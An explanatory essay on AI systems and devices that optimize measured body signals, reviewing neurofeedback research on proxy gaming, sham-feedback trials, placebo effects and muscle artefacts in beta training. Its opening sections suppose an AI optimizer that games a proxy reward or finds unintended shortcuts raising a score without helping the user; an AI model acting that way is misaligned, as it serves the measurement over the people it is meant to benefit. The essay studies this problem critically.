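# What happens when AI systems optimize users' measured physiological states

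## How a system steers a body signal, and what a sham trial tests

In biofeedback training, people see or hear a live measurement of their own body, such as heart rate, skin conductance, muscle tension or breathing, and try to change it. When the measurement comes from the brain, practitioners call the training neurofeedback. According to *Neurofeedback, Self-Regulation, and Brain Imaging* (Thibault, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2015), neurofeedback grew out of biofeedback in the 1960s, when researchers who were already training people to alter their heart rate and blood pressure began to ask whether people could alter their brain activity too. Practitioners have since offered it for attention problems, epilepsy, insomnia, depression and chronic pain.

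Consumer headbands, watches and rings now use the same signals, as does software that picks sounds, messages or electrical stimulation to shift them. If such software learns which choices improve some measure of the user's state, it is an AI wellbeing optimizer. All of these products act on a measurement, while their users care about sleep, attention, distress or how well the day goes. Neurofeedback is a useful guide to these products because studies comparing it with fake feedback provide evidence on whether changing the measurement helps the person.

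### A headband that plays the weather

The Muse is a meditation headband from the Toronto company InteraXon. It has two sensors on the forehead, two at the ears and three for reference, according to the trade magazine Electronic Products & Technology. The sensors pick up the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp, known as the electroencephalogram or EEG. According to Santa Clara University's *getting to the birds* (2018), an app then classifies the wearer's state as active, neutral or calm. The app plays sounds based on that state. According to Muse's *Stop guessing, start Musing*, the wearer hears peaceful weather when the mind is settled and storms when it is busy. A wearer who hears a storm tries something to change it, such as returning attention to the breath. The sensors measure the result, the weather changes or stays the same, and the cycle repeats.

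This is a closed loop, in which a measurement of the person decides what the system does next, and the system then measures the effect. The step from measurement to decision deserves the most suspicion. An example screen from Muse rates a session "57% Calm", with 3 minutes 27 seconds calm and 1 minute 49 seconds neutral. The calm time is about two thirds of that session, so the percentage is not a plain share of minutes. Some formula converts the electrode signal into a calm score, and the wearer is training to raise that score.

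Research loops are easier to inspect. Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, placed an electrode near the back of each participant's head and showed them a grey circle. Software took the latest two seconds of EEG, measured how strong the fluctuations between 8 and 12 cycles per second were, and enlarged the circle when they were stronger. It repeated this one, five or ten times a second. The participants only had to make the circle grow by thinking.

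In both loops, the person does the learning. The rule that turns the signal into a sound or circle can stay the same for months while the wearer learns how to change the signal. With an AI wellbeing optimizer, the system does the learning. For example, an app might have four soundtracks and a heart-rate sensor on the user's wrist. Each evening it plays one track, records how far the heart rate falls in ten minutes, and plays the more successful tracks more often. The user doesn't need to try anything, or even know what the app is optimizing. If the user happens to lie down whenever the rain track comes on, the app will attribute the fall caused by lying down to the track and keep playing it.

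The two kinds of learning can also run together, with a person adapting to software that is adapting to the person.

### The signals

Engineers divide the EEG into frequency ranges called bands. Maaz and colleagues use the common limits: theta from 4 to 8 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), alpha from 8 to 12, the sensorimotor rhythm from 12 to 15 and beta from 15 to 30, though many laboratories start beta at about 13. A band's power is the strength of the fluctuations in that range. Scalp electrodes also pick up blinks, jaw tension and movement. Any part of a recording that does not come from the intended source is called an artefact, and it can raise band power just as brain activity can.

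Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. In a heart beating about sixty times a minute, three successive gaps between beats might last 960, 1,030 and 1,010 milliseconds. A common way to measure HRV is to square the changes from gap to gap (here 70 and −20), average the squares and take the square root, which gives about 51 milliseconds. The heart speeds up a little when we inhale and slows when we exhale, so a change in breathing alone can change HRV.

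A stress score reflects the body less directly than heart rate or HRV does. A watch detects pulses, software calculates heart rate and HRV from them, and a formula turns these into a number labeled "stress". Because the watch doesn't detect stress itself, stairs, coffee, a fever and a quarrel can all move the score in the same direction.

### The proxy problem

The target outcome is what a system is meant to improve, and the proxy is the quantity it acts on instead. Designers use proxies because no sensor can report within half a second that someone's life is going better. Problems start when a brain or program in the loop gets good at raising the proxy, which can then rise without the target outcome improving.

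Call a rule for choosing what to do next a policy, written π. Let R be the proxy reward, V the value of the target outcome, and E the average to expect when following a given policy. Let π_R be a policy that does best on the proxy. Then

$$\pi_R \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}[V] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V],$$

and the second relation can be a strict inequality. In words, the policy that earns the most expected proxy reward need not be the one that does the person the most good. AI researchers call this reward misspecification, a term that Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, applies to meditation headbands. Some invented numbers for a headband wearer make it concrete.

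| What the wearer does | Expected calm score | Expected fall in distress, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Goes over the day's worries | 30 | 0 |
| Rests attention on the breath | 60 | 4 |
| Holds face and jaw very still | 70 | 0 |
| Drifts towards sleep | 75 | 1 |

A beginner who stops worrying and attends to the breath raises both the score and the benefit, so a study of beginners might well find that higher scores go with less distress. But the feedback keeps rewarding any further rise in the score. A wearer who keeps following it ends up half asleep, with a score of 75, and has lost three of the four points of benefit. A proxy that works under light optimization can therefore become misleading under heavier optimization, and early results with a device may be a poor guide to the hundredth session.

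The formula allows for a proxy to fail but doesn't guarantee that it will. If resting attention on the breath also earned the highest score, pursuing the score would do no harm. Only trials can therefore show whether a particular proxy fails.

### What sham feedback holds constant

Suppose people with insomnia sleep better after twenty sessions of neurofeedback. They have also decided to do something about their sleep and spent hours sitting quietly with an attentive trainer and impressive equipment, which could itself have helped. Neurofeedback has unusually many features that could have this effect. Thibault and colleagues list dozens of sessions, expensive machinery, the allure of brain science and experimenters who poorly conceal the results they hope to see.

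In a sham feedback trial, the control group wears the same sensors, hears the same instructions and watches the same kind of display as the treatment group, but the display does not depend on the trained signal of the person watching. *Control Freaks* (Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2019) describes two main ways to produce sham feedback. Researchers can generate an artificial signal with realistic size and rhythm, or they can replay another participant's feedback, which is called yoked feedback. With yoking, each control participant sees as much apparent success as the real trainee whose session is replayed. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* (2026) uses yoking for this reason, because people who think they are doing well try harder and expect more.

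The trainees must not know which group they are in, and neither must the trainers, who might otherwise encourage one group more warmly. This makes the trial double-blind. *Consensus on the Reporting and Experimental Design of Clinical and Cognitive-Behavioural Neurofeedback Studies* (Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues, 2020), a checklist for researchers, extends blinding to the people who rate the outcomes and, when possible, the statisticians. It also recommends checking how well the blinding of participants and experimenters worked.

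Practical details can break the blinding in a sham trial. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* used replayed EEG from people in neither group as its sham feedback. The researchers ruled out a control group without feedback because everyone in the room would have known who was in it. They also ruled out replaying the real group's recordings, because they would have had to test that group first, which would have revealed the allocation.

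Participants sometimes notice the sham despite blinding. In *A novel music-based real-time fMRI neurofeedback interface modulates interhemispheric connectivity* (2026), people who had not heard of any sham still mostly picked a real run as their best and a sham run as their worst. Some said they tried harder after a sham run. Sorger and colleagues warn that participants who detect a sham can become frustrated and less motivated, in which case a difference between the groups may reflect discouragement in one of them. They also note that many yoked studies never reported whether the blinding worked. Some researchers dispute that sham is a fair control because it gives people nothing real to learn, an objection that appears in *Neurofeedback of Slow Cortical Potentials in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2017).

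Even a perfect sham trial cannot rule out two explanations for a benefit. The mental exercise might work just as well with no display, and testing this requires a group that practises it without feedback. Or the benefit might come from learning to control any signal, so beating the sham would not show that the targeted brain signal matters. Sorger and colleagues cite a brain-scanner study in which children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved after learning to control either the intended brain region or an unrelated one. In adults with depression, however, learning to control the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, reduced symptoms, while learning to control a parietal region did not.

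### Dividing up an improvement

A trial with three groups can split an improvement into parts. In a hypothetical trial, symptom scores improve by 10 points with real feedback, 9 with sham feedback and 3 with no treatment.

- The specific effect is 10 − 9 = 1 point. This part needs feedback that depends on the trained signal.
- The nonspecific effect is 9 − 3 = 6 points, from expectation, attention, coaching, effort and routine.
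- The remaining 3 points would have come anyway.

A clinic that treats only the first group sees a 10-point improvement and is right that its clients are better, but wrong to credit the feedback for all of it. The single point due to the feedback is hard to measure precisely. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 and each group has 50 people, the 95% confidence interval around that point runs from about −3 to +5. A trial would need roughly 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small sham trials that find "no difference" can rule out a large specific effect, but often can't rule out a modest one.

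Change that would have happened anyway includes ordinary recovery and a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a person's distress score varies between 15 and 27, with an average of 20, and a trial admits only people who score 25 or more. The person joins during a bad week, and a month later will probably score nearer 20 even if the treatment has no effect. The same applies to people who buy a device during a bad week.

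Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, measured spontaneous improvement, placebo effect and treatment effect in 37 trials with 2,900 patients. The treatments were mostly psychological or physical, such as cognitive behaviour therapy and acupuncture. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with placebo and 1.01 with active treatment. Spontaneous improvement therefore made up 24% of the total and placebo 20%, with the treatment accounting for a little over half. The spontaneous share was 35% in depression and about zero in insomnia, so readers can't correct an uncontrolled result by subtracting a standard percentage. The untreated patients also knew they were untreated, which may have inflated the placebo share.

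Three of the four blood-pressure trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues set aside had observed patients for four to eight weeks before assigning treatment. By then, high readings from bad weeks had already returned to usual levels, so little change from the statistical effect remained. The same review found that 90% of BMJ articles that mentioned the "placebo effect" mistakenly used the term for everything that happened in the placebo group. In the invented trial, that would mean calling all 9 points a placebo effect when 3 of them would have happened without the placebo.

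The division applies to the proxy as well as to the symptoms, though researchers check this less often. Maaz and colleagues randomly gave 60 healthy young adults real or sham feedback on their alpha power, and added 32 people from an earlier experiment who had only watched the circle. Alpha rose during training in the real group, which on its own would look like learning, but it rose equally in the sham group and in the watchers. The team calculated that the data were over a hundred times more likely if alpha rose at the same rate in the groups than if the rates differed. The comparison with the watchers is weaker because they were not part of the randomization. In a follow-up, *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, Maaz, Dia and colleagues (2026) reversed the rule so that the circle grew when alpha fell. Alpha still rose. At least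 over one session, alpha seems to rise in people who sit and look at a circle for half an hour, whichever feedback they get.

### When the parts do not add up

The subtraction assumes that the parts add. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* (2023) writes out this additive model beside versions in which the components multiply or differ between groups. If c is change that would have come anyway, n the nonspecific effect and s the specific effect, the additive version for the invented trial is

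$$\text{no treatment} = c, \qquad \text{sham} = c + n, \qquad \text{real} = c + n + s.$$

Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested whether the effects of a drug and of believing you have taken it add up. Volunteers had painful salt-water injections into the jaw muscle. They received either a painkiller or a placebo, and were separately told that they were or were not getting a painkiller. Among those told they were not, the drug cut pain by about 4,650 units, on a measure that combines intensity and duration. Belief alone cut it by about 1,630. If the two effects added, together they would have cut pain by 6,280, but they cut it by 5,460. An ordinary trial would subtract the effect of belief from the combined effect, giving 3,830 and understating the drug's effect by about 18%. The result only just reached statistical significance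 (p = 0.049), and short-lived pain in healthy students is very different from months of training.

*Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (TDCS) at Fp3–Fp2 Reduces the Face Inversion Effect* (2026) describes an experiment by Allaert and colleagues in which real brain stimulation and positive expectations each improved accuracy on an eye-movement task, but the two together did no better than either alone.

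The 1 point in the invented trial therefore measures only what the real signal adds for people who already expect to benefit. Someone with no expectations might gain more from the signal, or might gain less if it only works for people who are trying. But 1 point is close to the right figure for a person deciding whether to buy a device they already believe in.

### Three ways to fail

Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in a way that does not improve the target outcome. It need not be deliberate. The drowsy headband wearer is gaming the calm score, but may mistake the higher score for progress. A trial shows gaming when real feedback raises the proxy more than sham feedback does but improves the target outcome no more than sham. The alpha rise in the Marseille experiments was drift, not gaming, because it was no larger with real feedback than with sham.

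A placebo-driven effect is a change in how people feel that comes from believing in the system or its reading. The sign of one is that people improve as much with sham feedback as with real feedback, and more than people who get nothing. The improvement may be worthwhile, but it does not depend on the sensor. Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, suggest a mechanism. They trained healthy volunteers over six scanner sessions to lower activity in two emotion-related brain regions and, as a control, to raise it. The volunteers showed no consistent learning, but their mood changes tracked how successful they felt, whichever direction they were training. However, they rated success and mood after the same session, so feeling successful may have improved their mood, a good mood may have raised their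 success ratings, or both.

In one form of dependence, called skill dependence, a person loses the benefit when the device is taken away. If the benefit persists without the device, that is called transfer. The 2017 ADHD trial prepared children for transfer by running one block in four without continuous feedback and sending them home with memo cards to practise from. A test of transfer also needs a control group. Maaz and colleagues ended their session with a block in which the circle stayed still. Alpha kept rising in people who had trained with real feedback, but it also kept rising in the sham group and in people who had never trained, so the rise alone doesn't show that training taught a skill people could use unaided.

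In judgement dependence, a person trusts the device's number over their own feelings. Researchers can test for it by asking people each morning how rested they feel, showing them a sleep score that is secretly false on some days, and asking again. Small revisions are reasonable, since a good instrument can tell people things they did not know. But someone who wakes up refreshed and cancels the day's plans because of a low score is trusting the score over their own feelings, and will do the same when it is wrong by accident.

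## Alpha-wave training in the 1970s

The German psychiatrist Hans Berger reported in 1929 that alpha was the main brain rhythm in people who sat relaxed in a dark room with their eyes closed. It faded as they grew drowsy and stopped when something startled or frightened them. Later researchers described the relationship between alpha and arousal as an upside-down U, with alpha highest when a person is awake and at ease, and lower towards either sleep or panic. Orne and Wilson (1978), in *On the Nature of Alpha Feedback Training*, describe how that curve became the rationale for a therapy.

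### How alpha became a target

The training began in Chicago in 1958. In *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning of the EEG*, Kamiya (2011) recalls wondering whether people could feel their own alpha waves come and go. He had volunteers lie with their eyes closed and rang a bell about five times a minute. Each time, he asked them to guess whether they were in the alpha state, then told them whether they were right. Six people were guessing almost perfectly within 50 to 500 trials.

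He then replaced the guessing with a tone that sounded whenever alpha was strong enough. Most people raised their alpha over about four sessions, but Kamiya suspected that some of the rise came from getting used to the laboratory (Maaz and colleagues found similar drift within a single session decades later). So he asked ten new people to alternate between raising alpha for five minutes and lowering it for five, and eight managed it. By the end, alpha was present 53% of the time when the group tried to raise it and 17% when it tried to lower it. Trying hard tended to backfire at first, and one man complained that Kamiya had invented a "diabolical device" that made people fail if they tried to succeed. Several people described the high-alpha state as alert calmness, though others did not.

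Barbara Brown, at a veterans' hospital in California, linked lights of different colours to alpha, beta and theta brain waves and let 45 people play with them for an hour. Afterwards they sorted more than 100 mood words by colour, matching words such as "calm" and "peaceful" with the alpha colour and "irritated" and "frustrated" with the beta colour. Other researchers had recorded unusually strong alpha waves in meditating yogis and Zen masters, which suggested that a machine might help people learn more quickly what meditators spend decades practising.

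The public took to the idea quickly. Time magazine reported a "pop-alpha cult" of profit-seeking trainers and customers in search of "instant Zen". Scientists hoped to help claustrophobics relax in enclosed spaces, and a Texas school was trying alpha training on hyperactive children instead of tranquilizers. Orne (1982), in *Perspectives in biofeedback*, recalls the 1969 Santa Monica meeting where the field settled on the word "biofeedback". Perhaps more than half of the 142 people there had come because of alpha.

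The argument they found persuasive runs roughly as follows:

1. Calm, wakeful people show a lot of alpha, and frightened people show little.
2. Feedback can teach people to produce more alpha.
3. So a frightened person who learns to produce more alpha will become calm.

The third step follows only if alpha and calm stay together when somebody is deliberately pushing on alpha, which is the proxy problem again.

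### Gains that began from a low baseline

In 1971 Hord, Naitoh and Johnson wrote in *Intensity and Coherence Contours During Self-Regulated High Alpha Activity* that it was "generally accepted" that people could learn to raise their alpha waves above resting levels. The psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague David Paskewitz, working in Philadelphia, began by repeating the training, which at first seemed to work. Sixteen men watched a light that turned green when alpha was present and red when it was absent, and their alpha rose from 2 seconds a minute to 8 over one session.

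But the light went off during the rest breaks, and in the dark the men's alpha returned to a much higher level without any training. *Alpha, biofeedback and arousal/activation* (Orne and Wilson, 1977) reports that ten people in a later experiment averaged about 35 seconds of alpha a minute while resting in darkness. The comparison is rough because the laboratory had picked those ten partly for their plentiful alpha, but it makes a fourfold gain that ends at 8 seconds much less impressive.

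Light was apparently suppressing the men's alpha, and they were recovering part of the loss. Paskewitz and Orne (1973), in *Visual Effects on Alpha Feedback Training*, tested this by replacing the coloured light with tones and training nine students in total darkness, in six sessions about a week apart. Before each set of trials, the students had five minutes to play with the tones. The table compares their best minute of play with their best training trial.

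| Condition | People | Rise in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Total darkness, first session | 9 students | 7.2% (not significant) |
| Dim light, seventh session | 8 of the same students | 55.7% |
| Dim light, first session | 7 new students | 96.8% |

In darkness, the students' alpha was no higher in the sixth session than it had been three minutes into the first. They never significantly exceeded the level they had shown at the very start, sitting in the dark with their eyes closed. With a dim lamp on, the same students then appeared to learn a great deal, because the light had lowered their starting point.

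Looking seems to affect alpha more than light itself does. In an unpublished experiment that Orne and Wilson describe, nine people sat in complete darkness and waited for a very faint light. Their alpha dropped steeply as soon as they began searching, before any light appeared, in several cases almost to zero. Straining to hear a very faint sound had little effect. Trainees who watch a feedback light can therefore raise their alpha by no longer really looking at it. Orne and Wilson compare them to a student who is good at mathematics but panics in tests, and whose marks can rise a lot without any new learning of mathematics.

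Paskewitz and Orne point out that people can usually block alpha within a trial or two, for instance by picturing a scene. Most of the gap between Kamiya's 53% in "up" periods and 17% in "down" periods may therefore come from volunteers blocking alpha in the "down" periods. If his ten volunteers had rested at 50%, for example, the upward training would have added only three percentage points.

A more recent experiment, reported by Biswas and Ray (2019) in *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect for Participants*, found the same limit. Each of the 24 participants heard a mix of real, replayed and constant tones, and did not know that some of the feedback was false. With eyes closed, their alpha did not rise significantly over the experiment. Real feedback did help people whose alpha tended to fade during a 50-second trial to sustain it, but people who gained more alpha did not find the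 task more relaxing.

### Ten volunteers and a warning tone

Alpha training could still have a use. If fear lowers alpha as light does, training might teach people to overcome the fear. Orne and Paskewitz (1974) designed the experiment in *Aversive Situational Effects on Alpha Feedback Training* to demonstrate this, and they expected it to work.

Male students first had an ordinary alpha feedback session, in which the experimenters took care to put them at ease. The experimenters then invited 22 who had alpha at least a quarter of the time to return for a session with painful electric shocks, and ten agreed. At that session, an experimenter attached shock electrodes to their lower legs, did not say when the shocks would come, and turned out the lights. After four ordinary five-minute feedback trials, the students were told that a third tone would now sometimes sound, and that they could be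 shocked only while it was on. The tone would sound only when alpha was absent, so they could avoid the risk of shock by producing alpha.

Five more trials followed, each divided into ten half-minute segments, five with the warning tone in use and five without. Each trial included one or two shocks of varying strength.

The students were clearly afraid. Their average heart rate rose from about 73 beats a minute by more than 10 when they heard the rules. Spontaneous skin responses (brief changes in how well the skin conducts electricity) became far more frequent. Most students later described acute discomfort and apprehension, and an infrared camera had shown anxious faces.

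The students' resting alpha fell only from 59.1% to 57.9% when they knew that shocks were coming, and it rose slightly after they heard the rules. Neither change was significant. In the first shock trial, alpha was lower in the dangerous segments than in the safe ones, but the difference had disappeared by the third trial. All ten students returned for another session, which produced very similar results.

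Orne and Paskewitz acknowledged that they had no control group and that people who volunteer for electric shocks may be unusual. They also thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that 50 minutes of earlier feedback had taught the students to hold their alpha steady under threat. A group given false feedback might have helped, although Orne later wrote that people in the laboratory's early alpha studies typically sensed within ten minutes that false feedback was wrong. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest average fall in alpha.

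Still, the result is bad for the therapy on either reading. If the students had learned nothing, then alpha did not track their fear. If they had learned to keep alpha up, they had done so while their hearts raced and they felt no relief, which would be a clear case of proxy gaming. They had a strong reason to keep the tone off and did not need to calm down to do it.

Individual responses also varied widely around the averages. Orne and Wilson report that after the shock instructions one student's alpha fell by 70%, while two students' alpha rose by 40%. Each student's pattern was similar in both shock sessions. The laboratory found the same split when people did mental arithmetic in the dark. On their second visit, seven people produced more alpha while counting backwards than at rest, and four produced less. During a much harder subtraction task, the seven still produced more and the four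 still produced less. A program that rewards alpha in everyone could therefore reward relaxation in one user and agitation in another.

### Where the pleasant feelings came from

People in Orne's laboratory rarely described the blissful state that Kamiya and Brown had reported. They had signed up for an experiment in conditioning, with no promise of an alpha state. The few who felt calm did so during the feedback trials, when they had much less alpha than during the breaks in the dark. Nobody reported an "alpha state" during the breaks. So the amount of alpha could not have caused their calm.

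Expectation was an obvious possible explanation for the "alpha experience". In a 1974 experiment, Walsh gave each of 40 students alpha feedback, instructions about what to expect, both, or neither. The experience required both. Commercial trainers who told customers how wonderful alpha would feel were therefore supplying a necessary part of the effect. But the instructions were not enough by themselves, so suggestion alone did not explain the experience.

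### What the defenders had

Hardt and Kamiya replied in 1976 that other recording methods and longer training might lift alpha above its resting level. Orne and Wilson accepted the possibility but wanted a convincing demonstration. In 1978, Hardt and Kamiya reported stronger evidence from training people with high or low trait anxiety to raise and lower their alpha. In the high-anxiety group, anxiety fell in proportion to the rise in alpha and increased when alpha fell. In the low-anxiety group, who were better at controlling alpha, the two were unrelated. Orne's shock volunteers were not anxious patients, so his result can't refute this one. However, Hardt and Kamiya compared raising alpha with lowering it, not real feedback with sham feedback. People may become less anxious simply because they feel they are succeeding at a relaxation exercise.

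In *Operant Enhancement of EEG-Theta Activity*, Birbaumer cites two controlled studies of people who imagined frightening scenes during treatment for anxiety. Their distress faded as alpha increased, but Birbaumer adds that nobody had yet shown alpha to be necessary for the relief. *A review of EEG biofeedback treatment of anxiety disorders* (2000) judges alpha training effective, but also reports that training people to suppress alpha works, though less well, and that feeling successful plays an important part. These findings fit poorly with the theory that alpha causes the calm. Clinicians have since trained trauma patients to lower alpha, while some consumer headsets reward higher alpha. *Alpha activity neuromodulation induced by individual alpha-based neurofeedback learning in ecological context* (Grosselin, Breton and colleagues, 2021) reports a 12-week test of one such headset. Alpha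 rose only with real feedback, but relaxation and anxiety improved about as much with sham feedback.

Kamiya's original claim, that people can sense their alpha, has held up better than the therapy. Orne and Wilson failed to reproduce it and suspected a flaw in the timing. When someone has a lot of alpha, an experimenter must wait longer for a moment without it, so the participant can infer from a long gap before the bell that alpha is absent. *Conditional discrimination of electroencephalogram alpha amplitudes in humans* (2026) describes a new version of the experiment that removed this and other clues. Three of five people could still tell high alpha from low, but the sample is tiny, and the ability to sense alpha does not show that alpha is calming.

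### Why the old correlation had held

Berger and later researchers did see alpha drop in frightened people, but Orne and Wilson's best guess is that most of those people were also in an unfamiliar place, with something new to look at. A 1959 study of 44 men by Johnson and Ulett fits this explanation well. The more anxious men had less alpha on their first visit to the laboratory, but anxiety and alpha were unrelated on the second and third visits. The evidence for the upside-down U was also weak. A 1965 reanalysis found that the curve appeared only when researchers combined data from people whose alpha rose with arousal and people whose alpha fell, and that a single person rarely followed the whole curve.

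If that guess is right, a nervous newcomer in a lit room looks around, which suppresses alpha. Orne and Paskewitz's students were just as nervous, but they knew the laboratory, had nothing to look at, and could avoid shocks by keeping their alpha up. The correlation had been observed in people at rest or startled in a strange room, and it did not hold once the situation and the incentive changed. By the early 1980s, when Orne reviewed a symposium on clinical biofeedback, none of the contributors discussed treating patients with alpha training.

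## Beta-wave training that trained muscles

Trainers usually reward beta waves to sharpen attention, and have worked with children with ADHD, athletes and older people. In the alpha experiments, people could raise the trained signal without becoming calmer, but most of that signal came from the brain. Beta trainers can't count on this, because beta waves are faster than alpha waves and the muscles of the head also produce electrical activity at beta frequencies.

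### Why tension looks like beta

Scalp electrodes pick up muscle tension because contracting muscles produce bursts of electrical pulses, which spread through the tissue. According to *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013), muscle activity can reach about 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt) near the temples, while brain waves just above the beta range can be smaller than 1 microvolt.

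Even slight muscle tension can contaminate an EEG recording of beta waves. Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003), in *EMG contamination of EEG*, asked 25 adults to raise their eyebrows or clench their jaws at about 15% of full strength. The signal from the forehead muscles was strongest between 20 and 30 Hz, which is within the beta range. The signal from the jaw muscles peaked at 40 to 80 Hz, with a smaller peak near 20. Electrodes near the top of the head picked up muscle activity at frequencies above 12 Hz on average, and above 8 Hz in some people. In six of the 25, the muscle activity formed waves that resembled a beta rhythm.

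Sitting still doesn't remove the problem. *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* found that some muscles around the head stay active at rest. In *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022) recorded six volunteers before and during complete paralysis. Beta power was about twice as high before the paralysis, and the difference was larger away from the centre of the scalp. Earlier paralysis experiments that Muthukumaraswamy reviews found that muscle activity increased when people did mental tasks. Someone trying hard at neurofeedback may therefore raise the score through muscle activity alone.

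Suppose measured beta power is the sum of one unit from the brain and one unit from muscle, which is roughly what the paralysis results suggest. If the software gives a reward when the total rises from 2 to 3, a trainee can earn it by doubling either part. Most people can double a faint tension in the forehead within seconds, but nobody can tell them how to double their beta waves. Trainees repeat whatever earned the reward, and tension will usually earn it first.

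### The dots on the target

Paluch, Jurewicz and colleagues (2017) describe this happening in a fairly ordinary training course in *Beware*. Thirty-two healthy male students each attended eight sessions over one to two months, with ten three-minute blocks per session. A screen showed a shooting target with four green dots, which the student had to bring together in the centre. For 14 students, the dots moved inwards when EEG activity between 15 and 22 Hz rose. Of the 18 controls, six had to lower the same activity, and 12 watched dots that followed a computer-generated pattern unrelated to their EEG. The students did not know that a sham group existed, and the trainers' software displayed sham sessions as ordinary ones.

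In seven of the 14, the trained signal rose by about one standard deviation between the first and last blocks of a session. But activity between 22 and 45 Hz, which the training did not target, rose just as much. The other seven showed no change, and neither did the controls.

The researchers had already cleaned the recordings. Their software discarded any second in which the signal strayed more than about five standard deviations from normal, then any whole block in which a student's 22–45 Hz activity was far from his own average. This removed about 3% of the data but left almost all the muscle activity in. Both steps removed only unusual values, and muscle activity wasn't unusual for a student who tensed his forehead in nearly every block.

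The raw recordings revealed the tension. For some students, they consisted mostly of long runs of sharp, fast waves. Three judges reviewed every session and marked a student as a muscle user if more than half of his sessions showed this pattern. They marked nine students. Two statistical methods that used only the 22–45 Hz activity identified eight of the same nine, and the researchers treated the last as a non-user. One method was trained on the judges' labels, so its agreement with them adds little evidence, but the other was not. Seven of the eight muscle users came from the group rewarded for raising beta. The eighth was in the sham group, and his muscle activity showed no trend during the sessions.

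Without that check, the study would have looked like a success. If the seven trained students who did not use muscle tension showed no change, the 14 trained students averaged a gain of about half a standard deviation in beta power, while the controls gained nothing. The sham group would have made the mistake more convincing, because students learned to use tension only where it moved the dots. Comparing real and sham feedback on beta power alone would have shown an effect specific to real feedback, even though that effect came from the forehead muscles.

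### Who knew, and who was pleased

After the last session, four of the seven muscle users mentioned changing their muscle tension. The other three either had not noticed or did not think to report it. If they had not noticed, they were gaming the proxy unintentionally. Someone who breathes slowly to relax may likewise raise a heart score without trying to, and a learning program may find a shortcut that nobody put there. Half the trained group learned to use their muscles even though the hired professional trainers had asked everyone to sit still and stepped in whenever they saw too much movement.

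The students also rated the training from 1 (not effective) to 5 (effective).

| Group | Students | Trained signal rose | Average effectiveness rating | Reported a benefit outside sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising beta, muscle users | 7 | Yes | 3.29 | 2 |
| Raising beta, non-users | 7 | No | 3.00 | 2 |
| Controls | 18 | No | 4.17 | 13 |

The controls were the most satisfied, although most of them had watched dots unrelated to their brain activity. Paluch and colleagues suggest that a placebo effect may be strongest when people have no real control of the feedback to disturb it. A student with a real display can see that he is failing. Because the paper reports no test of attention, the satisfaction ratings are the closest thing to a measure of the target outcome, and they don't show that raising the signal with muscles helped anyone.

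Among the muscle users, the three who did not mention tension rated the training higher than the four who did (3.67 against 3.00) and felt more in control of the dots. The paper's text gives the opposite order for both ratings, but its figures show the order given here. Groups of three and four are far too small to compare reliably.

Seven of the 14 students used their muscles, but with so small a sample, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The difference from the controls, of whom one in 18 did so, is more reliable, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred experiments. The seven students who didn't use their muscles are too few to rule out a modest rise in real beta waves, and muscle activity could have hidden such a rise in the others. The researchers also formed the subgroups after seeing the data, and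 all the students were young men.

### The same shortcut elsewhere

Similar cases come from research on brain–computer interfaces, which let people with severe paralysis control a device through their EEG. McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation*, followed seven people learning to steer a cursor to the top or bottom of a screen, a task with a 50% chance of success by guessing. Two of them hit the target 78% and 68% of the time in their first session, apparently by using their muscles. The researchers checked the recordings between sessions and, when they found muscle activity, urged people to relax their faces. By the tenth session, the two people's hit rates had fallen to 58% and 48%, and they never gained control through brain waves. Two others tensed their muscles mainly on trials they missed, probably out of frustration, and this faded as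 they learned. Muscle activity in a recording can therefore reflect struggling as well as gaming. The researchers had picked two of the seven as examples, so the study can't show how common either pattern is.

Paluch and colleagues avoided the kind of false success that an earlier study had reported. According to McFarland and colleagues, the apparent brain control in a 1999 study of an EEG-controlled hand prosthesis, which recorded from the front of the head, was actually muscle activity. A fuller analysis led to the study's retraction.

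Training at lower frequencies is less likely to reward muscle activity, but it still can. In *Train Your Brain?*, Dessy, Mairesse and colleagues (2020) rewarded 15 engineering students for raising the sensorimotor rhythm, at 12 to 15 Hz, measured at the top of the head. One student found that he could raise it by moving his forehead muscles, and the experimenter had to correct him. The software was already withholding rewards when activity between 21 and 30 Hz was too high, which should have kept muscle tension from being rewarded.

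### Trainees who could not name a strategy

It would help trainees to know what to do instead of tensing their muscles. In *Learning to modulate one's own brain activity*, Kober, Witte and colleagues (2013) let 20 adults use any mental strategy they liked over ten sessions. Ten tried to raise the sensorimotor rhythm and ten tried to raise gamma waves at 40 to 43 Hz. After the first session, everyone described a strategy, such as picturing colours, concentrating, relaxing or cheering the bar on.

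After the last session, four people in the sensorimotor group said they no longer used any particular strategy, and all four had improved over the ten sessions. The six who still used a strategy had not improved on average. Kober and colleagues think control may become automatic, like riding a bicycle, and that deliberate effort gets in the way. They recommend telling trainees to "just do it".

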